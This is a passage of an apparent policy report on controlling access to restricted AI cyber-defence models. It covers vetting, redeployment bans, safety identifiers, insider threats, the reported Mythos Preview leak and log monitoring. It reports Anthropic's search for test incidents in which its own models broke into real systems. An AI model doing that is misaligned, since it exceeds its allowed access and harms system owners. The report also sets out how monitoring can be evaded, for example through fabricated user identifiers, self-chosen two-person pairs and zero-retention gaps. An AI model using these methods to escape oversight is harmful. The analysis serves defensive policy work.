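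A match in the register should lead to a review rather than an automatic refusal everywhere. Two companies may have admitted the same person for good reasons, and a mistaken entry could otherwise exclude an innocent researcher from every leading model. The trouble police had in Indiana and Tennessee is another reason for care, since an organiser can learn from a refusal which identity has stopped working. A developer could instead leave a suspicious applicant on ordinary access while it looks for connected accounts. Waiting is riskier when the person already has a vetted account, because the model may answer their requests in the meantime.

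## Whether enterprise-only access limits who the end users are

A developer that sells only to companies has far fewer customers to check, and brokers of cheap accounts will find it hard to become customers. But the developer may never check the companies' users, who type the requests. If it approves 50 firms with 2,000 seats (individual logins) each, it gives 100,000 people access after vetting 50 customers.

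If one of those firms builds the model into a public chatbot with a million users, the model has about 1.1 million end users, 91% of whom came through that firm. The developer can still truthfully say it sells only to approved enterprises. But if the chatbot forwards whatever people type and returns whatever the model answers, the restriction is nominal, because anyone can use the model by signing up with that firm.

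The number of users can also be much smaller than the seat count suggests. In a programme like Daybreak, where administrators choose who gets access, each of the 50 firms might give access only to a security team of 40, for a total of 2,000 people. "Fifty approved firms" could therefore mean 2,000 people or 1.1 million, so a safety case should state how many people can send requests.

### Who knows the end user

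A company can use a model in three ways. It can use the model internally, such as when a bank's security staff scan the bank's own code. It can use the model on behalf of a client, such as when a consultancy's testers probe a hospital's network and send the hospital a report. Or it can become a redeployer, such as when a software company builds the model into a product that outsiders operate.

The bank's staff and the consultancy's testers work for a company that the developer has approved. The users of a public product usually don't, and the product's owner may know nothing about them except an email address. The developer's knowledge gets thinner with each company that stands between it and the person typing:

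| Who sends the requests | Who knows them by name | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| An individual with their own account | The developer, if it checks identity | The result of that check |
| Staff of an enterprise customer | Their employer | Accounts or API keys that belong to the employer |
| Staff of a company that buys through a cloud platform | Their employer, while the platform knows only the company | Its own approval of the company, if it insists on one |
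| A contractor working for the customer | The contractor's firm, and perhaps the customer | A login that may look like an employee's |
| Users of a public product | The product's owner, if it checks | The owner's API key, perhaps with a code for each user |

Companies can reach Daybreak through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, but OpenAI still has to approve them by the standard route. Without that condition, OpenAI would be relying on whatever checks Amazon runs on people who rent its computers.

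OpenAI leaves most of the choice of users within an approved company to the customer. The employee who submits the application form goes through an identity check and a check of basic company information. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona contacts the person named on the form to verify the business, and OpenAI then does its own checks. After approval, the customer's workspace owner assigns access to users and groups, so in a firm with 2,000 seats, perhaps only one person has shown OpenAI an identity document.

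Daybreak Red customers must also use single sign-on, which makes employees log in through their employer's own system. This is useful because someone who leaves the company should lose access to the model along with their email. Single sign-on helps less with API keys, since even the employer may not know who used a key unless it keeps its own records.

OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber restrict use to the customer's "own personnel" without defining the phrase, so it is unclear whether contractors qualify. Under OpenAI's ordinary business agreement, a customer's end users can include consultants and agents. A bank could reasonably decide that an outside consultant with a bank login is one of its personnel, and OpenAI could reasonably disagree. A developer should specify in the contract whether contractors qualify, especially since outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's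 Mythos through a contractor.

### What OpenAI's contracts require

OpenAI's ordinary agreement of May 2025 lets a customer build the models into its own applications and offer those to end users. The customer may not resell or lease its account, or sell or transfer API keys. A firm therefore can't give an outsider its key, but it can build a chatbot that passes the outsider's questions to the model. OpenAI's 2026 version for US government buyers has the same clause on end users.

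The Trusted Access for Cyber addendum, which organisations accept when they apply, is much stricter:

| | Ordinary agreement (May 2025) | Cyber addendum (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anyone the customer authorises, including users of its products | The customer's own personnel with a valid need |
| Transfer | No resale of accounts or API keys | No sharing of credentials with third parties, and no sharing or sale of the capabilities without OpenAI's written consent |
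| What the customer must report | Unauthorised access | Unauthorised access, suspected use outside the approved purposes, and changes to what it stated on the form |
| OpenAI's right to audit the customer | None | None, though OpenAI may demand documents or assurances |
| Customer's liability | Capped at a year's payments, with exceptions | No cap |

The only audit reports in the ordinary agreement are those OpenAI gives to customers who want to know how secure its services are.

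Security testing for clients has become more restricted. The addendum allows a customer's staff to do authorised security testing and doesn't rule out testing for clients. But by November OpenAI's onboarding guide excluded "externally offered security services" from its definition of internal work. A consultancy that tests hospitals' security would need to join the separate partner programme, even if every hospital had given permission. A bank that tests a supplier's system with the supplier's consent would presumably still be doing internal work.

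OpenAI's additional terms for government access allow contractors and security vendors to use that access only for the approved government work, not to protect their own companies or develop commercial products.

#### Which duties reach the end user

Someone who uses an OpenAI customer's chatbot isn't bound by OpenAI's contract with that customer, because they haven't agreed to it. OpenAI instead requires the customer not to "permit" its end users to break the rules, and leaves the customer to write rules that those users accept. xAI does much the same in its enterprise terms, which require customers not to let any third party sell or rent out the service.

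Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a company that receives confidential information may share it only with employees, contractors and others who are bound to confidentiality at least as strictly as the company is. The agreement has no similar requirement that end users accept the rules against misuse.

Several clauses only determine who is liable. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its applications. It must also indemnify OpenAI, meaning it covers what OpenAI has to pay others because of the customer's breach. Suppose someone uses the customer's chatbot to attack a hospital, and the hospital wins $50 million from OpenAI. The customer would owe OpenAI that sum only after the attack had happened, and a start-up with $2 million couldn't pay it.

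The threat of a large bill may still make customers more careful. The ordinary agreement already exempts indemnities from its liability cap, so the addendum mainly adds unlimited liability for OpenAI's own losses. This gives customers a good reason to watch their staff, but also a reason to keep quiet if they suspect someone, because OpenAI can suspend their access without a refund and then claim damages. A developer could get more reports by promising that customers who report their suspicions promptly will normally keep their access.

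The clauses that limit end users most don't depend on those users agreeing to anything. Under the addendum, only credentials that OpenAI has approved carry the special access. Under the ordinary agreement, OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend an end user's account, and can suspend it directly if the customer is slow to act.

### Trusting employers to choose the users

The best argument for selling to enterprises is that an employer knows things about its staff that a developer couldn't find out at a reasonable cost, such as who works on malware, who is on leave and who has just resigned. A company also has a legal identity and assets, so an injured party can find and sue it. Large firms have security staff who manage logins and investigate odd behaviour.

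Vetting every user individually would be expensive. At 15 minutes each, checking the 100,000 people in the example would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 reviewers working for a year. If 15% of the staff were replaced each year, the developer would also have to check 15,000 new people annually.

But employers mostly judge whether people suit a job, and seldom ask whether they would misuse a powerful model. A company hiring an accountant might check her references and criminal record. It is unlikely to consider whether she should have a tool that can write exploits, because no such tool came with the job when it hired her. Its security team mainly looks for attacks on the company, so it might not notice an employee using the model to attack someone else. And some employers don't know who their staff are, as the North Korean workers in the New Jersey case showed.

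Corporate groups raise the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's ordinary agreement lets a customer's affiliates, such as subsidiaries and sister companies, share the customer's workspace. A developer that vetted the parent company may know nothing about how an overseas subsidiary hires people.

Employers' knowledge is therefore most useful when the group with access is small and has a manager who understands its work. The security team of 40 is such a group, but a firm that turns the model on for all 2,000 employees is hardly selecting users. OpenAI advises administrators to leave Daybreak off by default in the workspace and turn it on only for the intended role. A developer could go further by asking each customer how many people have access, what they do and how the firm chose them, and repeating the questions every few months.

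### Microsoft's Limited Access programme

Microsoft has restricted sensitive AI services to chosen companies for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic have. Its Limited Access programme covers tools that identify faces, recognise speakers or create a synthetic voice. It also covers changes to Azure OpenAI's content filters and abuse monitoring, which makes it a close precedent for a vetted tier with fewer refusals.

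Microsoft accepts only "managed" customers, meaning those who work directly with its account teams. Applicants choose an intended use from a list on the registration form and may use the service only for that purpose. Microsoft denies applications from personal email addresses. It usually replies in 5–10 business days and may later ask customers to verify their information again. Being a managed customer shows mainly that a company matters commercially to Microsoft, so most of the programme's value comes from restricting uses.

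Registering a use suits a narrow service. If a company registers face verification for unlocking its office doors, the people who stand in front of the camera are end users, but they can't make the system do anything else. Registration limits a general-purpose model much less. A company might truthfully register a "customer support assistant", and its customers could still ask it about breaking into a server. To prevent that, the company would have to build a product that answers only support questions, and somebody would have to test whether it does.

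Microsoft also has a rule that covers everyone from its direct customers to the end users. Under the documentation for its video service, customers may not use Microsoft's facial recognition services, "or allow use" of them, by or for a police department in the United States. The word "for" extends the ban to a contractor who runs searches for the police and hands over the results. The rule is easy to understand, but Microsoft depends on its customers to know who their own clients are.

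Microsoft applied the programme to existing customers as well as new ones. It gave existing customers a year to apply, until 30 June 2023, after which anyone without approval would lose access (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). Developers that tighten their criteria should do the same, since they may know least about the customers they admitted under looser rules.

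### Controlling redeployment

#### Banning it

The simplest remedy is to forbid customers from redeploying the model at all. OpenAI does this for ordinary Daybreak customers, who may not resell their access, pass outsiders' requests to the models or embed the models in products for other people. In the seat-count example, an effective ban would remove a million end users.

OpenAI supports the ban with technical controls. A customer that also runs a public product has to keep Daybreak in separate internal projects. This prevents many accidents, but a customer could still connect its public product to a Daybreak project, by mistake or on purpose.

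The ban harms organisations, such as a small hospital with no security team, that would have used the model only through someone else's product.

#### Passing duties down by contract

A developer can let customers redeploy the model on the condition that their users accept the developer's rules. The rules then bind those users, and the customer has clear grounds for closing the account of anyone who breaks them. This does very little to keep attackers out, because someone planning a crime will accept the rules anyway.

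It would be more useful for a developer to require redeployers to verify their users' identities to a stated standard and keep the records for a year. OpenAI's ordinary agreement does a little of this. Customers promise that their end users aren't on sanctions lists or in embargoed countries. Customers also promise to follow any know-your-customer rules that export law imposes, but the agreement adds no such rules of its own.

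#### Identifying each user by a code

A redeployer can label each request with a code for the user who sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests creating this "safety identifier" by hashing the user's username or email address. OpenAI can then see that the same person sent 500 requests, without learning who that person is.

The main benefit of identifiers is that the developer can act against one person. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cyber activity from a customer that doesn't send them, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. For a customer that does, it may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. This gives a company with a million users a strong incentive to send identifiers, even though OpenAI only recommends them.

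OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a permanent block, in which OpenAI completely blocks an identifier after a clear violation and cannot unblock it. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening another account. This is hard because an attacker with a new email address gets a new identifier. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session identifier, which is even easier to replace.

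The codes can also pass through other companies. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a gateway, a service that forwards an application's requests to several developers, can send the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If two products hash the same email address in the same way, a developer could recognise one person using both. The developer would still need the product's owner to match the code to a name, and the owner might have only the email address.

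A dishonest customer can defeat the system by making up the user identifiers it sends to the developer. It could give one attacker a new identifier for every request, so that the requests looked like harmless questions from hundreds of different people. Identifiers are therefore good evidence about users only if the developer already trusts the customer.

#### Approving each product

A developer can treat each product as a separate request for access. OpenAI does this through its partner programme, an exception to the Daybreak ban. The *Daybreak Defense Network* offers managed services, in which partners use the models on clients' behalf, and product integrations, in which partners embed the model in a product that performs limited tasks and returns selected results. OpenAI's engineers help partners build and test their safeguards before launch.

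Darktrace, a security company, is one of the partners doing this. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* reports that the company's integrations will have "constrained inputs" and "bounded outputs", and that customers won't be able to use them as general-purpose cyber assistants. A million people could use such a product without having direct access to the model, because they can't decide what to ask it.

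Reviewers need to test those limits carefully, because a product that checks whether a software weakness is exploitable would be just as helpful to someone who uploaded stolen code as to its owner. The partner should have to show how it confirms that customers own the systems they submit. For managed services, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* recommends contracts that name the systems the provider may test and the people who can authorise advanced actions, along with records of what the model did.

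Product approval takes a lot of work, as OpenAI found when it reviewed GPT-3 applications one at a time, so it is more practical for a few dozen security products than for every chatbot. For a gated capability, a ban with approved exceptions seems best, and the developer should require identifiers from every product it approves.

#### Auditing the customer

All these remedies depend partly on what customers say about themselves, which the developer could test with an audit. An auditor could pick requests at random from the developer's logs and ask the customer to identify who sent each one, explain why that person had access and, for security testing, say who had given permission.

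The sample has to be fairly large. If the customer could explain all 20 requests in a sample, it might still be unable to explain as many as 14% of its requests overall, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300 requests, all of them explained. Security firms may object to showing an AI developer their clients' names and weaknesses, so an independent auditor could examine the records and tell the developer only how many requests the customer couldn't explain.

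## Misuse by people who passed the vetting

An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it. Insiders are hard to stop because they have already passed the checks. An employee could be using the model to steal from people even though an audit might confirm that every request came from an approved employee whose manager had agreed to it.

### Why screening finds few insiders

The best-known worked example concerns the polygraph, which the US Department of Energy used to look for spies among its laboratory staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) imagines testing 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The Council thought real polygraphs were less accurate.

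Whoever runs the test decides how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The Council worked out two settings:

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 (16%) | 39 of 9,990 (0.4%) |
| Spies among those who fail | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

These figures are consistent with the test's accuracy index. If the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width, a test with this index should catch about 79% of spies when it fails 16% of loyal employees, and about 20% when it fails 0.39%. Both columns therefore describe the same test with different cutoffs, and the only way to accuse fewer innocent people with it is to miss more spies.

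The cautious setting classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody would be correct 99.9% of the time. A developer who is offered a screening tool that is "99.5% accurate" should ask what share of misusers it catches and what share of honest people it flags.

Suppose a vetted tier has 20,000 users, 10 of whom will misuse the model this year. The sensitive test would flag eight of the misusers and about 3,200 honest users. If the developer rejected everyone flagged, it would exclude nearly a sixth of the defenders the tier was built for and still admit two misusers. Developers have no reason to think their checks of employers and certificates predict misuse even this well.

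A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the 1,606 employees who failed in the Council's example took another test of the same quality, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail again. Doctors often follow a cheap test with a more accurate one. But the Council found that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph, and it found no serious studies of combining several screening methods.

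The Council also distinguished between asking about a known event and screening people when nothing is known to have happened. Polygraph tests about a particular incident do much better than chance, though they are far from perfect. Screening employees is harder because the questions have to be vague, and screening applicants is harder still because the examiner is trying to predict what they will do. Vetting applicants for access to an AI model requires the same kind of prediction. A developer that searches its logs for whoever planned a reported attack on a hospital is asking about a known event, so it has a better chance of getting the right answer.

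Screening may still deter some people from applying, and the Council thought polygraphs probably did. It also warned that organisations can relax their other security measures when they trust a test too much. Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its programme in light of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending polygraph screening as options.

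### Continuing checks in nuclear and biological work

Organisations that handle nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens keep checking people after they admit them. In the United States, a personnel reliability programme typically has four parts:

1. Initial checks. Investigators look into the person's background, medical staff review their health, and an official interviews them and decides whether to certify them.
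2. Continuing evaluation. Supervisors and medical staff watch for changes such as heavy drinking, debt or severe distress, and investigators repeat the background check every few years.
3. Reporting by colleagues. Staff must report worrying behaviour in each other, and problems of their own that could affect their work.
4. A two-person rule. For the most sensitive tasks, two approved people must be present, each of whom knows enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

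An official can also suspend someone temporarily, for example while they take a medicine that makes them drowsy. Because suspension is not always a punishment, people should be more willing to report a colleague or themselves.

An AI developer can copy some of this. A penetration tester's employer might notice that she has started drinking, which the developer can't, so the contract could require the employer to suspend her access if it has concerns. The developer could also build a two-person rule into the product, so that a second approved tester has to confirm before the model attacks a live system. A freelancer has no colleague who can confirm, which is another reason to admit only organisations to tiers that allow attacks.

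#### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for about two decades. He had also helped investigators analyse the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

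That evidence was circumstantial. The spores in the letters resembled those in a flask Ivins looked after, and he had worked alone in the laboratory on several nights shortly before the mailings. But other scientists also had access to spores from the flask, and investigators found nobody who had seen Ivins post the letters. In 2011, an expert committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's former colleagues have never accepted that he did it.

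If the FBI was right, the laboratory missed several warnings. Ivins had a long history of mental illness and had described bouts of paranoia in emails the year before the attacks. The case for keeping him away from anthrax looks obvious in hindsight but would have been much harder to see at the time, because many people with depression or paranoid thoughts never hurt anyone. A laboratory that removed everybody with a psychiatric history would lose many harmless scientists and teach others to hide their problems.

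Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the case is a warning about insiders. The spores belonged to a strain that scientists used in research, so somebody with laboratory access was probably involved. The investigation also shows the harm a false accusation can do. The FBI spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before it concluded that Ivins was responsible, and the government later paid Hatfill several million dollars to settle a lawsuit.

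#### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, drew lessons from failures like this one. They warn organisations not to assume that insider threats happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve the problem, or that somebody will act on a red flag. They also warn that insiders may work together and often know how the security measures work.

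A developer could easily make the first of these mistakes. The project behind *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) studied casinos and drug companies, among other organisations. Those businesses have good reason to expect some of their staff to steal. A developer, by contrast, chooses each member of a vetted tier because they seem trustworthy. Its reviewers will therefore be tempted to look for an innocent explanation when a member does something odd, especially if that member works for a famous security firm.

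### Ransomware attacks by incident responders

AI developers built their defensive tiers for people who investigate break-ins and analyse malware. In 2023, three Americans with jobs responding to cyberattacks, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, also carried out attacks. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes how they used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The ALPHV BlackCat group supplied it in return for 20% of any ransom.

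Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia. Martin and Martino worked for DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. According to CyberScoop, the three attacked five American companies together. One, a medical company, paid them more than $1.2 million, and the other four paid nothing.

Martino also betrayed the clients he was negotiating for. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that BlackCat attackers paid him for confidential information about the negotiating strategies of five of his employer's clients, to help them demand as much as possible. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* says the five paid $75.25 million in ransoms, but that total comes from an AI-generated summary that editors reviewed, so it needs some caution.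 The clients would also have paid something without the leak.

Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025, and a court sentenced them to four years each. Martino pleaded guilty the following April and got 70 months. DigitalMint says it knew nothing about his crimes.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the men used an AI model, but all three would have looked like good candidates for a defensive tier. They had the right profession and worked for companies that did this kind of work, and a developer would have had no obvious reason to turn them down. Three criminals are very little evidence of how common such people are in a large profession, but their case shows that a developer can't treat a job in incident response as proof of good intentions.

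A two-person rule might not have helped either. Martin joined DigitalMint as Martino's colleague after the conspiracy had begun, so a firm that paired the two men would have had one criminal checking another. The usual argument for the rule assumes that pairs form at random, so that if one person in 1,000 would misuse a tool, only one pair in a million would consist of two such people. If users choose their own partners, conspirators will choose each other, so the customer's administrator or the software should assign the second person.

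Monitoring would have been difficult too, because the crimes depended on information and skills that the men needed for their jobs. Martino had to know how much his clients would pay, and he broke the law by passing that information on. Similarly, an incident responder who asks a model to take apart a piece of ransomware is doing ordinary work, and the request will look the same in the log if she later uses the answer to attack somebody.

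The men started their attacks in April 2023, 32 months before the first guilty pleas. A developer that closed accounts only after a conviction would have left them with access for all that time.

### The reported leak of Claude Mythos Preview

People outside a vetted tier can also get in with help from an insider who never applied to join it. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were also using the model, having gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

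According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds, from Bloomberg's story, that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used this person's access and information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was located, and it still had access to the model when Bloomberg published.

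Anthropic has confirmed much less. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access from one of its vendors' environments. It said it had so far found no breach outside that environment and no sign that anyone had compromised its own systems. These statements don't confirm who the users were, what part the contractor played or how long the access lasted. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation, so the claim that the group did nothing harmful still depends on Bloomberg's source.

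If Bloomberg's account is right, the group got in through a company that helped Anthropic develop its models, so even perfect vetting of customers such as Apple and Cisco would have made no difference. A safety case should count everybody who can reach the model, including the developer's own staff, contractors and testers. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that staff might misuse their access and that someone might get a job there under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

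David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Small individual risks add up in a group that large. If 4,000 people each had a one in 2,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is possible, but he offered no evidence for it beyond the leak itself.

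### Judging what admitted users do

After admitting users, a developer can watch what they do with the model, which is better evidence than where they work. Typically, software scans requests for signs of misuse and passes suspicious ones to a reviewer. The reviewer can ask for an explanation, reduce the user's access or close the account.

To supervise vetted users, a reviewer has to decide whether a particular use is legitimate. Developers started restricting users largely because they couldn't judge this from the text of a request, so supervision brings back the problem that vetting was meant to solve. Under the Daybreak terms, for example, OpenAI counts dual-use work as abuse if someone does it "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A request doesn't reveal the user's intent or authorization.

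Vetting makes it easier to judge whether a request is legitimate. When a known penetration tester asks how to get into a server, the reviewer can look at her other requests that month, compare them with her declared project and ask to see the client's written permission. An automatic filter has to decide in moments, usually without this information. If the tester refuses to show the permission, that can also be informative, since an honest tester should be able to show that her client agreed, even if she has to hide some details.

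Developers also continue to check automatically how vetted users use a model. When OpenAI gave verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less, its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. These blocks are useful against an insider because they don't depend on the user being trustworthy.

The number of requests makes human review expensive. Suppose 20,000 users each send 50 requests a day, and the software flags 2% of them. Reading the 20,000 flagged requests each day, at five minutes each, would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. Almost all of the flagged requests would be innocent, for the same reason that almost everyone who failed the Council's imaginary polygraph was loyal. The developer therefore needs a second automated stage that looks at the flagged requests together and sends people only the most worrying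 cases. It should test how many real cases of misuse this stage discards.

### Customers who don't want logs

A developer needs records to supervise its users, but many banks, hospitals and law firms want it to keep none. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer processes a request, returns the answer and discards both. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but it can't detect an attack spread across 12 harmless-looking questions, because the developer has discarded the first 11 by the time the last one arrives.

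Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reasons for its 30-day retention rule, which has applied to these customers' use of Fable and other Mythos-class models since June 2026. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and espionage campaigns may be visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

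Many regulated customers found even this difficult. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative designed with more than 100 of them. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any alerts to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. The customer then has to find people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

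OpenAI is trying to look for misuse across multiple requests without retaining customers' data. It acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Its proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August.

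The three arrangements differ in who can investigate:

| Arrangement | Who keeps the records | Who receives an alert | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Anthropic | Misuse that comes to light months later |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer | A dishonest customer, or an insider who handles the alerts |
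| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI doesn't keep the content | OpenAI | Cases where the signal alone doesn't settle what happened |

Sending alerts to the customer should work well when a thief steals a bank employee's login or a junior employee tries something criminal, because the bank knows its staff and can act at once. It works badly if the person misusing the model is also the one reading the alerts. Goldberg managed incident response, and someone in a similar job might well be in charge of the alerts at a company that used this system. The developer could reduce this risk by sending each alert to two departments, such as security and legal, and requiring the customer to report how it resolved the most serious ones. Neither measure would help much if the whole company were dishonest.

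Refusing zero retention is simpler for a vetted tier. OpenAI treats zero retention as separate from Trusted Access for Cyber, so getting one doesn't automatically bring the other, and approval for Daybreak doesn't grant zero retention either. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reported that OpenAI might place extra limits on its more permissive cyber models where it had less visibility, including under zero retention. Putting visibility first is sensible here. A bank that summarises contracts with an ordinary model can reasonably insist on privacy, but a firm that wants working exploits should accept that somebody independent may look at its requests.

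### Finding misuse and ending access

Even complete records don't guarantee quick detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts, and it didn't find a fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. The incidents were faults in testing and involved no customers, but the search shows how hard it is to check logs on this scale.

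Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but four known cases are too few to estimate what share of unknown ones the method would miss.

The fourth incident took about seven months to find, even though Anthropic ran the tests itself, had kept the transcripts and was by then looking for this kind of event. A customer's routine logs from January, kept for 30 days, would have been deleted months earlier.

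A developer can adapt the test with lent accounts to cover insiders by asking a few admitted users to act out a misuse plan against a dummy target, without telling the reviewers. It should record how many days pass before somebody intervenes and how many useful answers the users get in that time, because a skilled attacker may need only a few answers. In that case, reviewers who take a week to respond would be too late to prevent the attack, though they might still stop a second one.

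Once a developer has decided to close an account, it can do so in moments, but ending the person's access can be harder. The developer needs to find their other accounts, cancel any API keys they created and tell their employer, which may have given them another login. It also has to end their access to older models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in response to the government's order of June 2026, some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept their access to Mythos Preview. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The order named Mythos 5, so leaving the preview running may have been lawful. But if a developer expelled a user for misuse and cut off only the newer model, the user would still have a very capable one.

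Revoking a user's access doesn't recover what they have already taken. Someone who has saved a working exploit can still use it or give it to someone else. If the developer still has the logs, it can see which weakness the exploit targets and warn the software's maker. The developer should therefore review everything an expelled user received from the model, starting with the answers that could still hurt somebody.

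## What restricted access costs and who bears it

Developers vet and monitor users to stop a few people from misusing AI models, but honest people bear most of the burden. Developers never hear from many of them, because they couldn't apply.

### People who can't get in

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, which uses 2024 survey data. More than half are children whose births were never registered, and about 400 million are adults. About a fifth of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa lack an ID, and in Niger men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one.

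Few adults without an ID would apply to a vetted tier for security work. Many probably can't get online easily, since about 41% say they can't buy a SIM card. Requiring an ID for an ordinary chatbot would do much more harm, because it would shut out people who might use one to study or fill in official forms.

People with valid identity documents can still be denied access. Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, which may be all that someone waiting for a replacement passport has. It may also ban users after they pass the check if they are under 18 or created their account in a country it doesn't serve. A 17-year-old who finds and reports software flaws therefore has to wait until they turn 18, and an academic in Beijing can't get access even with a genuine passport. Some researchers have used unauthorised resellers instead.

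Freelance security researchers can meet every personal requirement and still fail, because the most permissive tiers admit almost nobody without an organisation.

### Who went without the restricted cyber models in 2026

The first organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Claude Mythos Preview were mostly American. Of eight European cybersecurity authorities that Politico asked about the model, only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. The Decoder reports that the German agency had learned something about how the model worked but couldn't test it.

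Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that in September ENISA had only recently begun testing Mythos 5 and still didn't have the newer version 5.1. The 18-day shutdown in June caused part of the delay, and for a while afterwards only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The two sides also spent months negotiating the terms. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

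According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI wrote to the European Commission offering access to its new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to its own. How long a European agency waited therefore depended partly on which company's model it wanted.

Indian organisations had similar trouble getting access. Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and the trade body Nasscom reportedly complained to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's expansion in June included some Indian organisations, but CERT-In, one of the country's main cybersecurity agencies, got access only around November.

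There is less evidence about small firms, because a company that never applied leaves no record and one that failed has little reason to announce it. Data Ingenious said in November that it had access to Mythos 5.2, but it has more than 3,500 employees, so its success doesn't show that a software company with ten staff could get access.

Nobody has measured how much harm these delays caused. ENISA got access about five months after the first partners. In that time, partners fixed flaws in widely used software, which also made Europeans and Indians safer. But those partners had no reason to check software that only one German state or one Indian bank runs. Anthropic also expected similar abilities to spread soon, so an authority that waited five months had much less time to prepare for them.

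### What admitted users give up

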